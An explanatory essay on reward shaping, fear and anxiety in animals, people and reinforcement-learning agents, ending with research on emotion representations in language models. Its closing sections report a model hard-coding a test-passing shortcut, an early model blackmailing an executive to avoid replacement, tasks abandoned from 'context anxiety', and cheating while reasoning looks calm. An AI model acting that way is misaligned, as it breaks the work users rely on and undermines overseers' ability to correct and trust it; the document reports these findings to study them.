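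Ending the episode early sometimes helps. In the four rooms, an agent that is already in the hall and does not need the key can leave at once and earn 5. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an alarm of 0.1 lasts until the agent visits the key room. If the alarm continued after the agent left the building, leaving at once would be worth 5 − 1 = 4 and visiting the key room first would be worth 4.05, so the agent would make a pointless detour. If the exit ends the episode, the alarm subtracts only 0.1 from the value of leaving at once, which is then 4.9, so the agent goes straight out.

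An agent may also be able to stop the penalty without ending the episode or completing the subgoal, for example by disconnecting the sensor that triggers it. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, doing this immediately is worth up to 100, as much as completing the subgoal. A separate penalty for ending the episode early does not apply, because the episode continues. Under the one-time bonus, disconnecting the sensor gains the agent nothing unless the program then records the subgoal as complete.

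## How do animals and people keep working towards distant goals?

A designer decides which steps earn an artificial agent a bonus or a penalty. Nobody does this for a squirrel storing nuts or a student revising for an exam, so psychologists have had to infer from behaviour what keeps them working. One long-standing answer is that signs of a coming reward become rewarding themselves. Another is that fear motivates the animal and relief from fear rewards it. A more recent proposal is that people take the early steps of a long plan because they feel proud of taking them.

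### Tokens and misbehaving raccoons

In the 1930s the psychologist John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a machine that released grapes. The chimpanzees then worked to earn chips, even when they could not spend them straight away. They also learned to prefer these chips to brass ones that bought nothing.

Psychologists call such a chip a conditioned reinforcer. It strengthens the behaviour that produced it because the animal has learned that the chip leads to food. Temporal-difference learning offers an explanation of how this works. Suppose a chimpanzee's estimate of future reward, V, is 0.5 before it does the work and 0.8 once it holds a chip. The chip is not food, so the reward r is 0. With γ = 0.9, the error r + γV(s′) − V(s) is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. That positive error makes the chimpanzee more likely to work again, much as a little food would.

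When r is 0, this error has the same form as a potential-based shaping reward whose potential is the animal's own estimates. If the machine stops giving grapes, the chip gradually stops being rewarding, just as the key loses its learned value after someone bricks up the door.

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting reward. In monkeys, these neurons at first fired when juice arrived. Once a cue reliably came before the juice, they fired at the cue instead, and their firing dropped if the juice did not come.

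Conditioned reinforcers weaken with distance from the food. In the 1950s Lewis Gollub had pigeons work through five stages for each delivery of food, with a different key colour for each stage. The birds paused for long stretches in the early stages, but pecked more steadily when the key stayed the same colour throughout. The first colour appeared only when food was still far off, so it had little value, and marking the stages with colours made it harder to keep the birds working through the early ones.

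Keller and Marian Breland, who had trained with Skinner and then ran an animal-training business, described a different failure in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). They wanted a raccoon to drop coins into a box for food. It learned to do this with one coin, although it was slow to let go. When it had to deposit two, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

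Their pigs did something similar with large wooden coins that they had to carry to a piggy bank. At first the pigs carried the coins eagerly. Over the following weeks they began to drop them, root at them and toss them in the air, until they needed about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet. The delay meant they got less food, and making them hungrier made the problem worse.

An agent that only maximised reward would have let go of the coin. The Brelands proposed that learned behaviour drifts towards an animal's instinctive ways of getting food. Raccoons rub and wash their food and pigs root for theirs, and they began to do the same to objects that had come to predict food. David and Harriet Williams found in 1969 that pigeons will peck a lit key that comes before food even when each peck cancels the food. A cue can therefore trigger an action because it predicts a reward, even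 when that action prevents the reward.

### Fear as the reward for moving

Avoiding harm is harder to explain than seeking food. An animal that jumps away in time receives no shock, and it is not obvious how the absence of a shock could reward the jump. In the 1940s, the psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer proposed an explanation known as two-factor theory. The animal first learns to fear a warning signal that comes before the shock. It then learns whatever action reduces the fear, because that reduction is rewarding.

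Neal Miller's 1948 experiment with rats supports the second part. He shocked the rats in a white compartment and let them run into a black one. He then stopped the shocks and closed the door between the compartments. The rats learned to turn a wheel that opened the door, and when the wheel stopped working, many learned to press a bar instead. They learned both actions without further shocks, so something about leaving the white compartment must have rewarded them.

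In 1953 Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne reported experiments with dogs in a box divided by a barrier. A signal came on, and ten seconds later the floor on the dog's side gave a very strong shock. The dogs soon learned to jump the barrier before the shock. When the experimenters switched the shock off for good, the dogs went on jumping for hundreds of trials, and many became faster.

The dogs never stayed long enough to discover that the danger had gone. Solomon, Leon Kamin and Wynne tried blocking the jump with a sheet of glass, so that the dogs had to stay through the signal and were not harmed. They also tried shocking the dogs on the side they jumped to. Neither method alone stopped most dogs from jumping, and some jumped faster into the new shock. Combining the methods worked much better.

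Practised dogs also looked calm as they jumped, which is hard to explain if fear drives the jump. Solomon and Wynne suggested that the dogs jumped too quickly for fear to build up, and that this kept them from unlearning the fear.

A later account, given by Michael Moutoussis and colleagues in 2008 and Tiago Maia in 2010, uses the actor-critic method from reinforcement learning. One part of the learner, the critic, estimates the value of each state, and another, the actor, stores how strongly the learner tends to choose each action. Both learn from the temporal-difference error.

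Suppose the shocks have lowered the critic's estimate for the warning signal to −1. Jumping leads to safety, which has a value of 0, so the error is 0 − (−1) = 1. This makes the actor more likely to jump, although the only benefit was avoiding the expected shock. With a step size of 0.1, the critic's estimate for the warning rises to −0.35 after ten safe jumps, −0.12 after 20 and −0.005 after 50. The errors shrink towards zero but do not become negative, so nothing weakens the tendency to jump.

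This explains how a dog can be calm and still jump. Kamin, Brimer and Black found a similar pattern in rats in 1963. They measured fear by how much the warning disrupted the rats' pressing for food. Rats that had avoided the shock 27 times in a row showed less fear than rats that had done so nine times.

The account may also explain why a single safe wait changes so little. If a dog stays after 50 safe jumps and no shock comes, the error is only 0.005, so the tendency to stay barely grows. However, animals can learn avoidance without a distinct warning. In 1966 Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline showed that rats will press a lever even if doing so only makes unpredictable shocks less frequent.

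In the actor-critic account, fear is a prediction of the shock and adds no penalty of its own. If fear is also unpleasant in itself, waiting carries a penalty, like the one that lasts until an agent picks up the key. *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* models dread this way. In one of its examples, a person can win or lose $100 on a coin flip but learns the result only after three periods. The more the dread of losing outweighs the pleasure of looking forward to winning, the less attractive the gamble becomes.

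Dread can also motivate someone to complete an unpleasant step. Suppose the pain of a dental filling is a penalty of 10, and each day of waiting adds a penalty of 1 from dread. Without discounting, the total penalty is 10 if the patient has the filling today and 20 if they wait ten days. A patient who felt no dread and discounted the future would put it off. But if cancelling the appointment also stops the dread, the patient can escape it that way instead, like the agent that ends the episode to escape a penalty.

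### Threats that spread back to early steps

The dogs acted ten seconds before the expected shock. People can act months before an expected harm, which is harder to explain. If someone trusts themselves to avoid a danger later, it should pose less of a threat now, and they have little reason to act early. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, give the example of a pedestrian. Cars are dangerous, but someone who can rely on themselves to follow traffic signals gains little extra safety by staying indoors.

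They propose that anxious people do not trust their later choices. In their model, the value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [w max Q(s′, a′) + (1 − w) min Q(s′, a′)].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each with probability p. The maximum and minimum are the values of the best and worst actions available in s′. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent trusts its own later choices. Setting w = 1 gives ordinary planning, while w = 0 means the agent expects to take the worst possible action at every later step.

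The agent's belief about its own future choices is false within the model. It picks the action with the highest value at every step, but it never expects to do so at later steps.

One simulation used an open grid with γ = 0.95. The grid had a rewarding square and a harmful one, and reaching either ended the episode. With w = 1, every square except the harmful one had a positive value, even those beside it. With w = 0.5, negative value spread from the harmful square to those around it. With w = 0, it spread further, and the agent took a longer detour on its way to the reward.

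The same equation can make an agent start a task early. Suppose an essay takes one day and costs 1 in effort, while missing the deadline costs 10. On each day the agent can write the essay or postpone it, and γ is 0.95. The expected cost of postponing is:

| Days left | Agent that trusts itself (w = 1) | Agent that half trusts itself (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.01 |
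| 5 | 0.81 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 5.23 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

The penalty for writing the essay is 1 on any day, so the agent that trusts itself waits until the last day, while the one that doesn't starts with seven days left. For a person who actually wastes half of all opportunities, w = 0.5 is an accurate forecast and starting early is sensible. Zorowitz and colleagues also accept that pessimistic assumptions can keep an uncertain agent safe, and they apply their account of anxiety to unrealistic pessimism.

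But distrust also shrinks the value of distant rewards. Suppose a goal worth 1 takes eight correct choices in a row, and any mistake ends the attempt with no reward. With γ = 0.95, an agent that trusts itself values the correct first step at 0.70. With w = 0.5, the value is about 0.005, so almost any small penalty for acting will stop the agent from trying. Anxiety of this kind can lead a person to prevent a distant harm, but it discourages them from pursuing a distant gain.

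Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why depression often follows anxiety. As their agent learns, negative value gradually spreads through the environment, and the agent may eventually expect no reward anywhere and stop acting. The spread could also make anxiety slow to treat, because even after therapy has corrected the belief about later choices, the person may have to relearn the values of many earlier situations one by one.

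### How well the model fits people

The model reproduces several laboratory findings. In one task, people pump up a virtual balloon and earn money with each pump, but lose that balloon's earnings if it bursts. They can cash out at any time, and more anxious people tend to do so earlier. In the simulations, agents with w = 0.6 cashed out earlier than agents with w = 1, and agents with w = 0.2 cashed out even earlier. They did so to guard against pumping too often later.

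Other researchers had already reported the balloon result, so matching it only weakly supports the model. A 2019 experiment by Fung and colleagues, in which people decided when to flee from a virtual predator, is a stronger test. The model implies that anxiety should matter only when people still have a later choice to make. More anxious participants did flee earlier from slow predators, which left time for later decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once.

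Other results have more than one explanation. For example, people often avoid a route that starts with a loss of 70, even when a large gain after the loss makes it the best route. Some researchers think people stop considering a route once they see a large loss. In Zorowitz and colleagues' model, a pessimistic agent considers the whole route but expects to choose badly after the loss and never recover it. They suggest varying only what follows the loss. This should change people's choices if the model is right, but not if people stop considering the route at the loss.

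Anxious feelings and avoidance do not always go together. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* describes a task in which people weighed rewards against unpleasant outcomes. People with more symptoms of anxiety felt more anxious during the task, but they did not choose the safe option more often. In the first sample, avoidance in the task was weakly linked to a general unwillingness to have negative experiences, but this link did not recur in the second. Only 16% of participants in one sample and 20% in the other had clinical levels of anxiety, so the result is weaker evidence about people with anxiety disorders.

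### Worry as planning

People also worry when they can do nothing about a threat at that moment. *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (Gagne and Dayan, 2022) treats this worry as offline planning, in which an agent works through possible futures between actions and updates its estimates. The benefit depends on how the agent weighs risk.

Conditional value-at-risk, a tool from finance, measures risk by averaging over only the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 10%. *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* uses this measure and distinguishes an agent that fixes its level of caution once, at the first choice, from one that applies the same level again at every step.

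The difference can be large. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a risky situation, which in turn has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100. The average loss is 1. An agent that looks at the worst 10% of outcomes for the whole plan expects to lose 10. An agent that looks at the worst 10% at each step expects to lose 100, because it assumes the bad outcome both times.

A very cautious agent makes the best use of its spare time by thinking through disasters, because they determine its estimates and it may find a way to prevent them. The title of an earlier conference paper, Gagne and Dayan's (2020) *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning*, states this claim. In their account, the agent plans well but is too averse to risk. Zorowitz and colleagues instead attribute the problem to a false belief.

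Some evidence supports both the caution and the planning. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), a large minority of healthy volunteers made markedly risk-averse choices by this measure. The review *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes a task in which people learned how likely each of two actions was to produce a reward token and a punishment token. Before each trial, they found out which token would count. People who worried more found it harder to ignore the punishment token when it could not harm them, which suggests that they were still planning around a threat that no longer applied.

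That result does not show that worry helps anyone reach a goal. A plan that deals with the threat ends the worry, but a person can usually imagine another threat. Worry that keeps restarting takes time away from the task.

### Pride in the first step

Fear explains why people avoid harm better than it explains why someone would begin fifteen years of training. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, considers an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor and signs up for a chemistry class. He argues that discounted future reward cannot explain the student's motivation. With one step a day and γ = 0.99, a reward 15 years away is discounted to about a trillionth of a trillionth of its original value. For the reward to keep half its value, γ would have to be about 0.99987. The student has also never been a doctor,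 so no past success has passed value back to the chemistry class.

Byrnes, who works on AI safety and models of the brain, concludes that something must reward the student now, and he thinks it is almost always what he calls approval reward. He proposes that the human brain innately rewards us when another person is paying attention to us and seems pleased with us. In his account, this reward then generalises to imagined approval, so that people feel proud of actions their friends or heroes would admire, even when alone.

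His other example is a person saving for three months to buy a car. Going without things is unpleasant, but the saver is proud of the plan and probably tells friends about its progress, so in this case the reward begins with the first deposit.

As further evidence, he points to how people react when a long plan seems to bring no approval. He says that when people take a highly paid job to give the money to charity, others often assume they are lying and really want the perks and status. He adds that the practice has become more common since a community that admires it developed.

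The argument from discounting rules out only learning by passing reward back through repeated experience. A person can also plan from a model of the world, without ever having reached the goal. Byrnes accepts this for shorter plans. For example, a hungry person will drive to buy food even if the trip is embarrassing, keeping the food in mind as the reason for going. Byrnes's claim about the student therefore depends on whether the thought of being a doctor can compete for years with more immediate attractions.

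Readers raised this and other doubts in replies to the post. One objected that if approval can explain saving for a car, it can explain almost anything, and asked what the theory predicts that its rivals do not. Another agreed that the good feeling starts at once but thought it comes from making progress, regardless of who approves. That reader's ageing parents had taken up exercise partly to please their child, but mainly because they had come to think it was worthwhile. Byrnes replied that approval is only one of dozens of innate drives and that others can also support long plans.

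Another reader suggested that people seek approval because it is a sensible policy in an uncertain world, and that no innate reward is needed to explain it. Byrnes answered that the behaviour starts early in life, and that people still care about admiration even when they know it will bring them nothing.

The post includes no experiment that separates the effect of approval from that of a sense of progress, so its account of the student remains a hypothesis. Secret projects would be a useful test, especially ones that a person expects others to look down on. If people persist with these as long as with admired projects of similar difficulty, a sense of progress is the better explanation.

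Approval can also come too early. In 2009 Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues reported experiments with students who intended to take steps towards a career, such as law students who planned to read law journals. The students acted less on intentions that someone else had noticed. Being noticed seemed to make them feel partly as if they had already become what they hoped to be. As a shaping reward, such approval has a familiar fault, because people receive it for announcing a plan whether or not they carry it out. If the approval were potential-based, a person who gave up would lose as much as they had gained.

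### Points computed for people

In *Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement* (2019), Falk Lieder, Owen Chen, Paul Krueger and Thomas Griffiths tested whether rewards calculated in advance could help people achieve their goals. They assumed that people procrastinate because they give too much weight to how a step feels now. If every step displayed points that reflected its long-term value, people who considered only the immediate reward would still choose well.

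They worked out the points by treating the task as a reinforcement-learning problem, solving it and using the values as the potential. Suppose one route loses 70 and then gains 140, while another gains 20 twice. The first is worth 70 in total and the second 40, but a short-sighted person prefers the second. Without discounting, the points are:

| First step | Immediate result | Value afterwards | Value at the start | Points shown |
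|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route with the loss | −70 | 140 | 70 | 0 |
| Route without it | 20 | 20 | 70 | −30 |

The points equal the immediate result plus the value afterwards, minus the value at the start. The person no longer has to look ahead, as with the ideal potential in the four rooms.

The researchers ran four experiments of increasing realism, from planning problems in a game to real work with a deadline. People who saw the points made better decisions faster. They also procrastinated less, finished more of their work on time and spent less time on unimportant tasks. In an earlier study in 2016, Lieder and Griffiths compared calculated points with points set by rougher rules and found that the calculated points avoided problems that the others caused.

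These experiments changed the rewards directly, so they are better evidence for shaping in people than stories about students and savers. The reason the points worked is less clear, because points calculated from the exact solution also reveal the best action. People may have followed them as advice, especially in the planning game. Advice seems a less complete explanation for the work with a deadline, where people usually know what they should be doing and put it off anyway.

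The method also needs a task that someone can write down and solve, such as a game or a short list of assignments. Nobody can calculate how much the first chemistry class is worth on a 15-year path into medicine.

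## What does a fear or anxiety signal do in an artificial agent?

Fear in animals begins before the harm does. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) gave artificial agents a signal that also came before the harm, to stop them from repeatedly returning to disasters they had learned to avoid.

The agents were deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the value of each action in each state and train on a store of past steps called a replay buffer. Suppose the buffer holds the last 10,000 steps and the agent has a disaster every 1,000. The buffer then contains about ten disasters, and each one lowers the estimates for the actions that led to it. The agent learns to avoid the disaster, and 10,000 steps later the buffer contains no examples of it. With no examples left to keep them low, the estimates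 for those actions drift as the network adjusts its estimates for other states, and eventually the agent repeats the disaster.

A larger penalty does not help, because once the buffer holds no example of the disaster, a penalty of 1,000 has no more effect than a penalty of 1. Keeping every past step only delays the problem, because disasters become a smaller and smaller share of the buffer. An agent that kept a separate table entry for each state would avoid this problem, since changing one entry does not affect the others, but most realistic tasks have far too many states for a table.

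### How intrinsic fear works

Lipton and colleagues call their remedy intrinsic fear. A second neural network, the fear model, learns which states tend to come before a catastrophe. The designer only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the program copies the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The number of states copied is called the fear radius. With a radius of 5, an episode that ends in a crash after 200 steps adds 5 states to the danger buffer and the other 195 to a safe buffer. Because catastrophes are rare, the program can keep every danger state permanently.

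After each step, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer (labeled 1) and half from the safe buffer (labeled 0). Its output for a state s, F(s), is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a catastrophe is within the next few steps.

The agent's own learning changes in one place. Q-learning normally moves the estimate for an action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With intrinsic fear, it moves the estimate towards

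r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, entering a state with a fear-model output of 0.8 reduces the agent's reward by 0.4. The penalty starts at zero and rises steadily to its full size, because Lipton and colleagues found that training was more stable when they phased in large penalties.

If the estimates drift and the agent heads back towards the edge, it now starts losing reward a few steps before it would fall, and those losses correct the estimates. The agent can therefore learn from an occasional near miss, which it still needs, without having to fall.

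### How much reward the signal can cost

The fear penalty does not come from a potential, so it can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much true reward this can lose. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, and a policy that is best without the penalty spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, then a policy that is best with the penalty loses at most λε of true reward per step on average.

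The proof is short. Under the penalty, the original best policy would lose at most λε per step. The policy that is best under the penalty must have a combined total of reward and penalty at least as high as the original policy's. Since the penalty can only subtract, the new policy's true reward is at least as high as its combined total.

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. But one of the experiments used λ = 40, and there the bound guarantees nothing once ε passes 0.025, because no policy can lose more than 1 per step. The bound also depends on the best policy staying away from danger. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave but injures the customer if it goes slightly closer than the best one. The best policy there seems to work inside the danger zone, so the theorem offers little protection.

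A second theorem shows that the loss caused by the fear model's mistakes shrinks in proportion to the number of examples the model has trained on. But the constant in the proof is 3,200, so the guarantee is of little practical use without an enormous number of examples.

### Hills, poles and arcade games

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to show the fault. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player by 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise, and the reward is the player's height. A player who goes past either end falls and dies. A good policy climbs to a safe height and turns back whenever the player goes above it. The ordinary network soon learned such a policy, but with more training it began always moving right, which took the player over the edge. With a fear radius of 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped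 falling within 14 runs.

In Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing task, some agents trained with a short radius survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model's output rose above zero only in the last five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to recover. In the better runs, the output was often between 0.1 and 0.5 well before that. Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20, and they suspect that the agent learned more from a graded warning than from a sudden one.

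A simpler remedy, training the ordinary network more often on its stored disasters, did no better than the plain version. So replaying disasters was apparently not enough, and the agent needed a penalty in the states leading up to them.

The last tests used three Atari games, with every lost life counted as a catastrophe. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher in all three. In Asteroids they also lost fewer lives, but in Seaquest they lost about as many as agents without it. The largest difference came in Freeway, where the agent scores only by getting a chicken across a busy road. The ordinary network scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross.

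### Fear taught by example

An agent with intrinsic fear has to experience some catastrophes before its fear model can learn. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to avoid this by showing the agent beforehand what danger looks like.

Their agent had to walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ended the episode but carried no penalty, so nothing told the agent that it had made a mistake. The researchers recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent walked into danger and 38 in which it did not, and trained a memory network on them. During training, the network compared the agent's last three views with these examples. If the resemblance to the dangerous ones passed a threshold, the agent received a penalty. A low threshold therefore penalised anything vaguely similar. An earlier version of the signal compared only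 a single view. The averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes, each lasting at most 150 steps, were:

| Fear signal | Episode length | Total penalty | Reward from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single view | 60.8 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 128.7 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135.4 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108.0 | −9.5 | 0.001 |

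The low and middle thresholds kept the agent alive longer, although the results varied by roughly ten steps either way. But the agent almost never reached the goal in any condition, while methods that start from a known good policy earn about 0.77 on this task. The abstract describes an agent that can solve such environments, but in these results the agent only survives longer.

The single-view signal failed because it never switched off. It acted as a penalty of about 0.49 on every step, so the agent learned to end the episode early. A fear signal has to fall when the agent moves to safety, or the agent can escape it only by dying.

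### Fear that calls for help

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use fear as a penalty and also as a reason to hand over the controls. Their driving agent has several models of the road, which predict what will happen over the next few moments. Its fear signal is

F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂,

where ĉ is the predicted probability of a collision or other violation, σ̂ measures how uncertain the models are, and β sets the balance between them. With β = 0.5, a predicted risk of 10% and an uncertainty of 0.6 give a fear of 0.35. An unfamiliar road can therefore raise the signal even when the models predict no particular danger.

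If fear passes a threshold, an expert policy briefly takes over, and the agent later learns from what the expert did. The threshold drops when the models have recently been predicting badly. The fear penalty rises when average fear is above a target and falls when it is below, so the agent isn't pushed to reduce its fear to zero, which for a driving agent would mean staying parked.

One test used recorded traffic from the self-driving company Waymo, including versions altered so that other cars cut in dangerously. On 100 scenarios that the agents had not trained on, averaged over five runs, the results were:

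| Method | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, dangerous traffic | Success, dangerous traffic | Speed, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% | 8.4 m/s |
| Earlier fear-based method | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% | 8.1 m/s |
| New method | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% | 7.9 m/s |

The new agent drove only about 5% more slowly than the standard one in dangerous traffic, so its safety did not come simply from driving very slowly. It is unclear how much the fear penalty contributed, because the agent also had an expert to learn from, which the standard algorithm lacked, and Hu and colleagues do not report a test that removes the penalty and keeps the expert. In trials with a small wheeled robot, their method reached the goal in all 80 attempts. A method that learned from human corrections without a fear signal reached it in 70, and the standard algorithm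 in 47, which suggests that expert guidance accounts for much of the benefit.

### From avoiding danger to reaching a subgoal

These signals keep agents away from danger. The experiments provide little evidence on whether a fear signal can also drive an agent through a chain of subgoals. The closest evidence comes from Freeway, where the agent with intrinsic fear learned to reach a distant reward that the ordinary network never found. But the chicken could also have avoided the cars by staying on the pavement, so the penalty probably helped by steering the agent away from crossings that failed, which made it more likely to find one that worked.

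Fear can pull an agent towards a subgoal only if completing the subgoal removes the danger. In Seaquest, for example, the player swims underwater and has to surface for oxygen before it runs out. But the fear radius was five moves, so the warning starts five moves before suffocation. If the surface is 15 moves away, that is ten moves too late. The short radius might explain why Seaquest was the game in which intrinsic fear did not reduce deaths, but Lipton and colleagues do not separate drowning from other deaths, and they suggest that the agent may have been trading lives for points.

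Better evidence comes from signals that nobody designed as fear. Singh and colleagues' search produced a thirst penalty that drove their agent to drink so that it could eat. The penalty depended on a step the agent had not yet taken, and the agent did not have to predict any danger.

Horned and Vanhée (2023), in *Models of Anxiety for Agent Deliberation*, propose agents with something closer to human anxiety. They follow psychologists who distinguish fear, a response to a fairly certain and immediate threat, from anxiety, which concerns a threat that may or may not materialise. In their logical model, an agent is anxious about a coming event if five things hold:

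- It has a goal.
- It believes the event may bring a danger that would defeat the goal.
- It is not certain either way.
- It wants to find out.
- It wants the danger not to happen.

An agent that was sure it would fail would not count as anxious.

The uncertainty gives the agent a reason to gather information, which a simple penalty for danger does not. In their example, Alice has studied hard for an exam but worries about unexpected questions. She goes back over her book and old papers to reassure herself and finds a topic she should study more, so her anxiety leads her to a useful subgoal. But she might instead find the uncertainty unbearable and skip the exam, which would end the anxiety just as well but abandon the goal.

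Whether Alice studies or stays at home presumably depends on how much she wants to pass compared with how much she wants the uncertainty to end. The model gives each wish a strength. Horned and Vanhée propose the model but report no experiment, so it is still unclear how often an agent built this way would prepare rather than run away.

### Desperation in a language model

Nobody deliberately gave language models a fear signal. They learn to predict text written by people, and a frightened or desperate person writes and acts differently from a calm one, so tracking emotions helps a model predict what comes next. Developers then train the model to play an assistant, and the model may use what it learned about emotions to determine how the assistant should act.

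Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity while it processed those stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. The result was an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with that emotion.

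The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reports taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the stated dose becomes dangerous, even if the rest of the message stays the same. The vectors also affect the model's choices. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities, then repeated the test while adding a vector to its internal activity as it read some of the options, a technique called steering. Adding "blissful" raised an option's rating by 212 points on the scale used to rate chess players, enough to turn an even choice into roughly 77 to 23. Adding "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points.

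Anthropic's summary of *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes what looks much like an anxiety signal. The model had to write a program that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector was barely active on the first attempt, rose after each failure and peaked as the model considered cheating. The model had noticed that the test lists shared a mathematical property, and it wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. The vector's activity subsided once the tests passed.

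To test whether desperation was causing the cheating, the researchers steered the model on a set of similar tasks. Adding "desperate" activity made it cheat more often, and adding "calm" activity made it cheat less. This is good evidence that the activity can cause cheating, but weaker evidence about how much ordinary cheating comes from desperation, since steering can push the activity beyond its usual range.

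A second test gave an early version of the model the role of an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out about an executive's affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs, though Anthropic reports that the released version rarely does this. The "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left. Adding that vector raised the rate of blackmail, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. An informal study of Google's smaller Gemma 3 12B model, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, also found that steering along a direction from calm to desperate could raise or lower the rate of blackmail.

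In these tests, desperation pushed the model into drastic action, but nervousness seemed to restrain it. Reducing the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, so a developer who damped both states might remove a useful restraint.

These vectors differ from the penalties in intrinsic fear, which reduce an agent's reward and so change its estimates. The desperate vector's activity shapes what the model writes next, but the experiments do not show that the model learns from the relief when that activity fades. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage, although the model can look back at earlier passages as it writes. They therefore do not provide a lasting signal like the penalty for an undone step.

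*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the representations alter the model's output but, unlike emotions in animals, do not reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation. It also points out that human emotions lack the consistent neural signatures that the vectors suggest. Neither point casts doubt on the steering results, which concern only how the representations affect the model's behaviour.

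### Rushing near a limit

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task may fill it. In September 2025 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported what it called "context anxiety" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model estimated that its window was nearly full, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished. It often did this with plenty of room left, because it underestimated how much remained.

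As a workaround, Cognition gave the model a window of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but stopped each task at 200,000. The model had no more usable room than before, but it behaved normally. This suggests that the apparent limit caused the rushing, rather than the actual shortage of space. However, Cognition gave no success rates and did not look at the model's internal activity.

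Anthropic reports that the "desperate" vector became active deep into a coding session, when Claude detected that it was using up its tokens quickly. This is a single example without steering, so it shows only that the two can occur together. A proper test would steer the model towards calm near the end of its context window and count how many tasks it finishes.

In a Pokémon run described in Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, the agent's written reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape when its Pokémon were low on health. Google called this simulated "panic" and observed that the agent's reasoning seemed to get worse at these times. For long stretches, the agent stopped using its route-finding tool. The report establishes only a correlation, because nobody varied the panic while holding the rest of the game fixed. Low health tends to come at difficult points in the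 game, and difficulty alone could have produced both the repetition and the mistakes.

### Alarms that are too loud, and alarms that stop too soon

Too strong a fear signal can keep an agent away from places it needs to go. The fear model's training makes this more likely because half of its examples come from the danger buffer, however rare disasters are. Suppose an agent has crossed a bridge 1,000 times and fallen off once, and that states on the bridge make up all of the danger buffer and a tenth of the safe buffer. A batch of 100 examples then contains 50 dangerous states on the bridge and about 5 safe ones. If the fear model cannot distinguish them, it should rate every state on the bridge at 50/55, or about 0.91, although only one crossing in a thousand ended in a fall.

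Avoiding the bridge makes the estimate worse. If the agent goes elsewhere and the bridge falls to 1% of the examples in the safe buffer, the rating rises to 0.99. The danger buffer keeps its old examples even after someone adds a railing, so the agent may go on avoiding a safe bridge, much as Solomon and Wynne's dogs went on jumping after the shocks had stopped. Hu and colleagues' adjustable penalty and expert takeovers can help the agent overcome this avoidance, since the expert can cross while the agent learns.

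The opposite problem occurs when an agent can stop the signal without removing the danger. A signal triggered by failing tests stops whenever the tests pass, for whatever reason. Claude's desperation subsided when its shortcut passed the tests, although the program still failed at the general task.

Anthropic suggests training models not to associate failed tests with desperation, or strengthening the representation of calm. It also proposes monitoring the vectors for early signs of bad behaviour, because the model's text may not reveal them. Steering towards desperation sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Anthropic also warns against training models to suppress emotional language, since the underlying activity might remain and the model might learn to hide it.

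### The welfare objection

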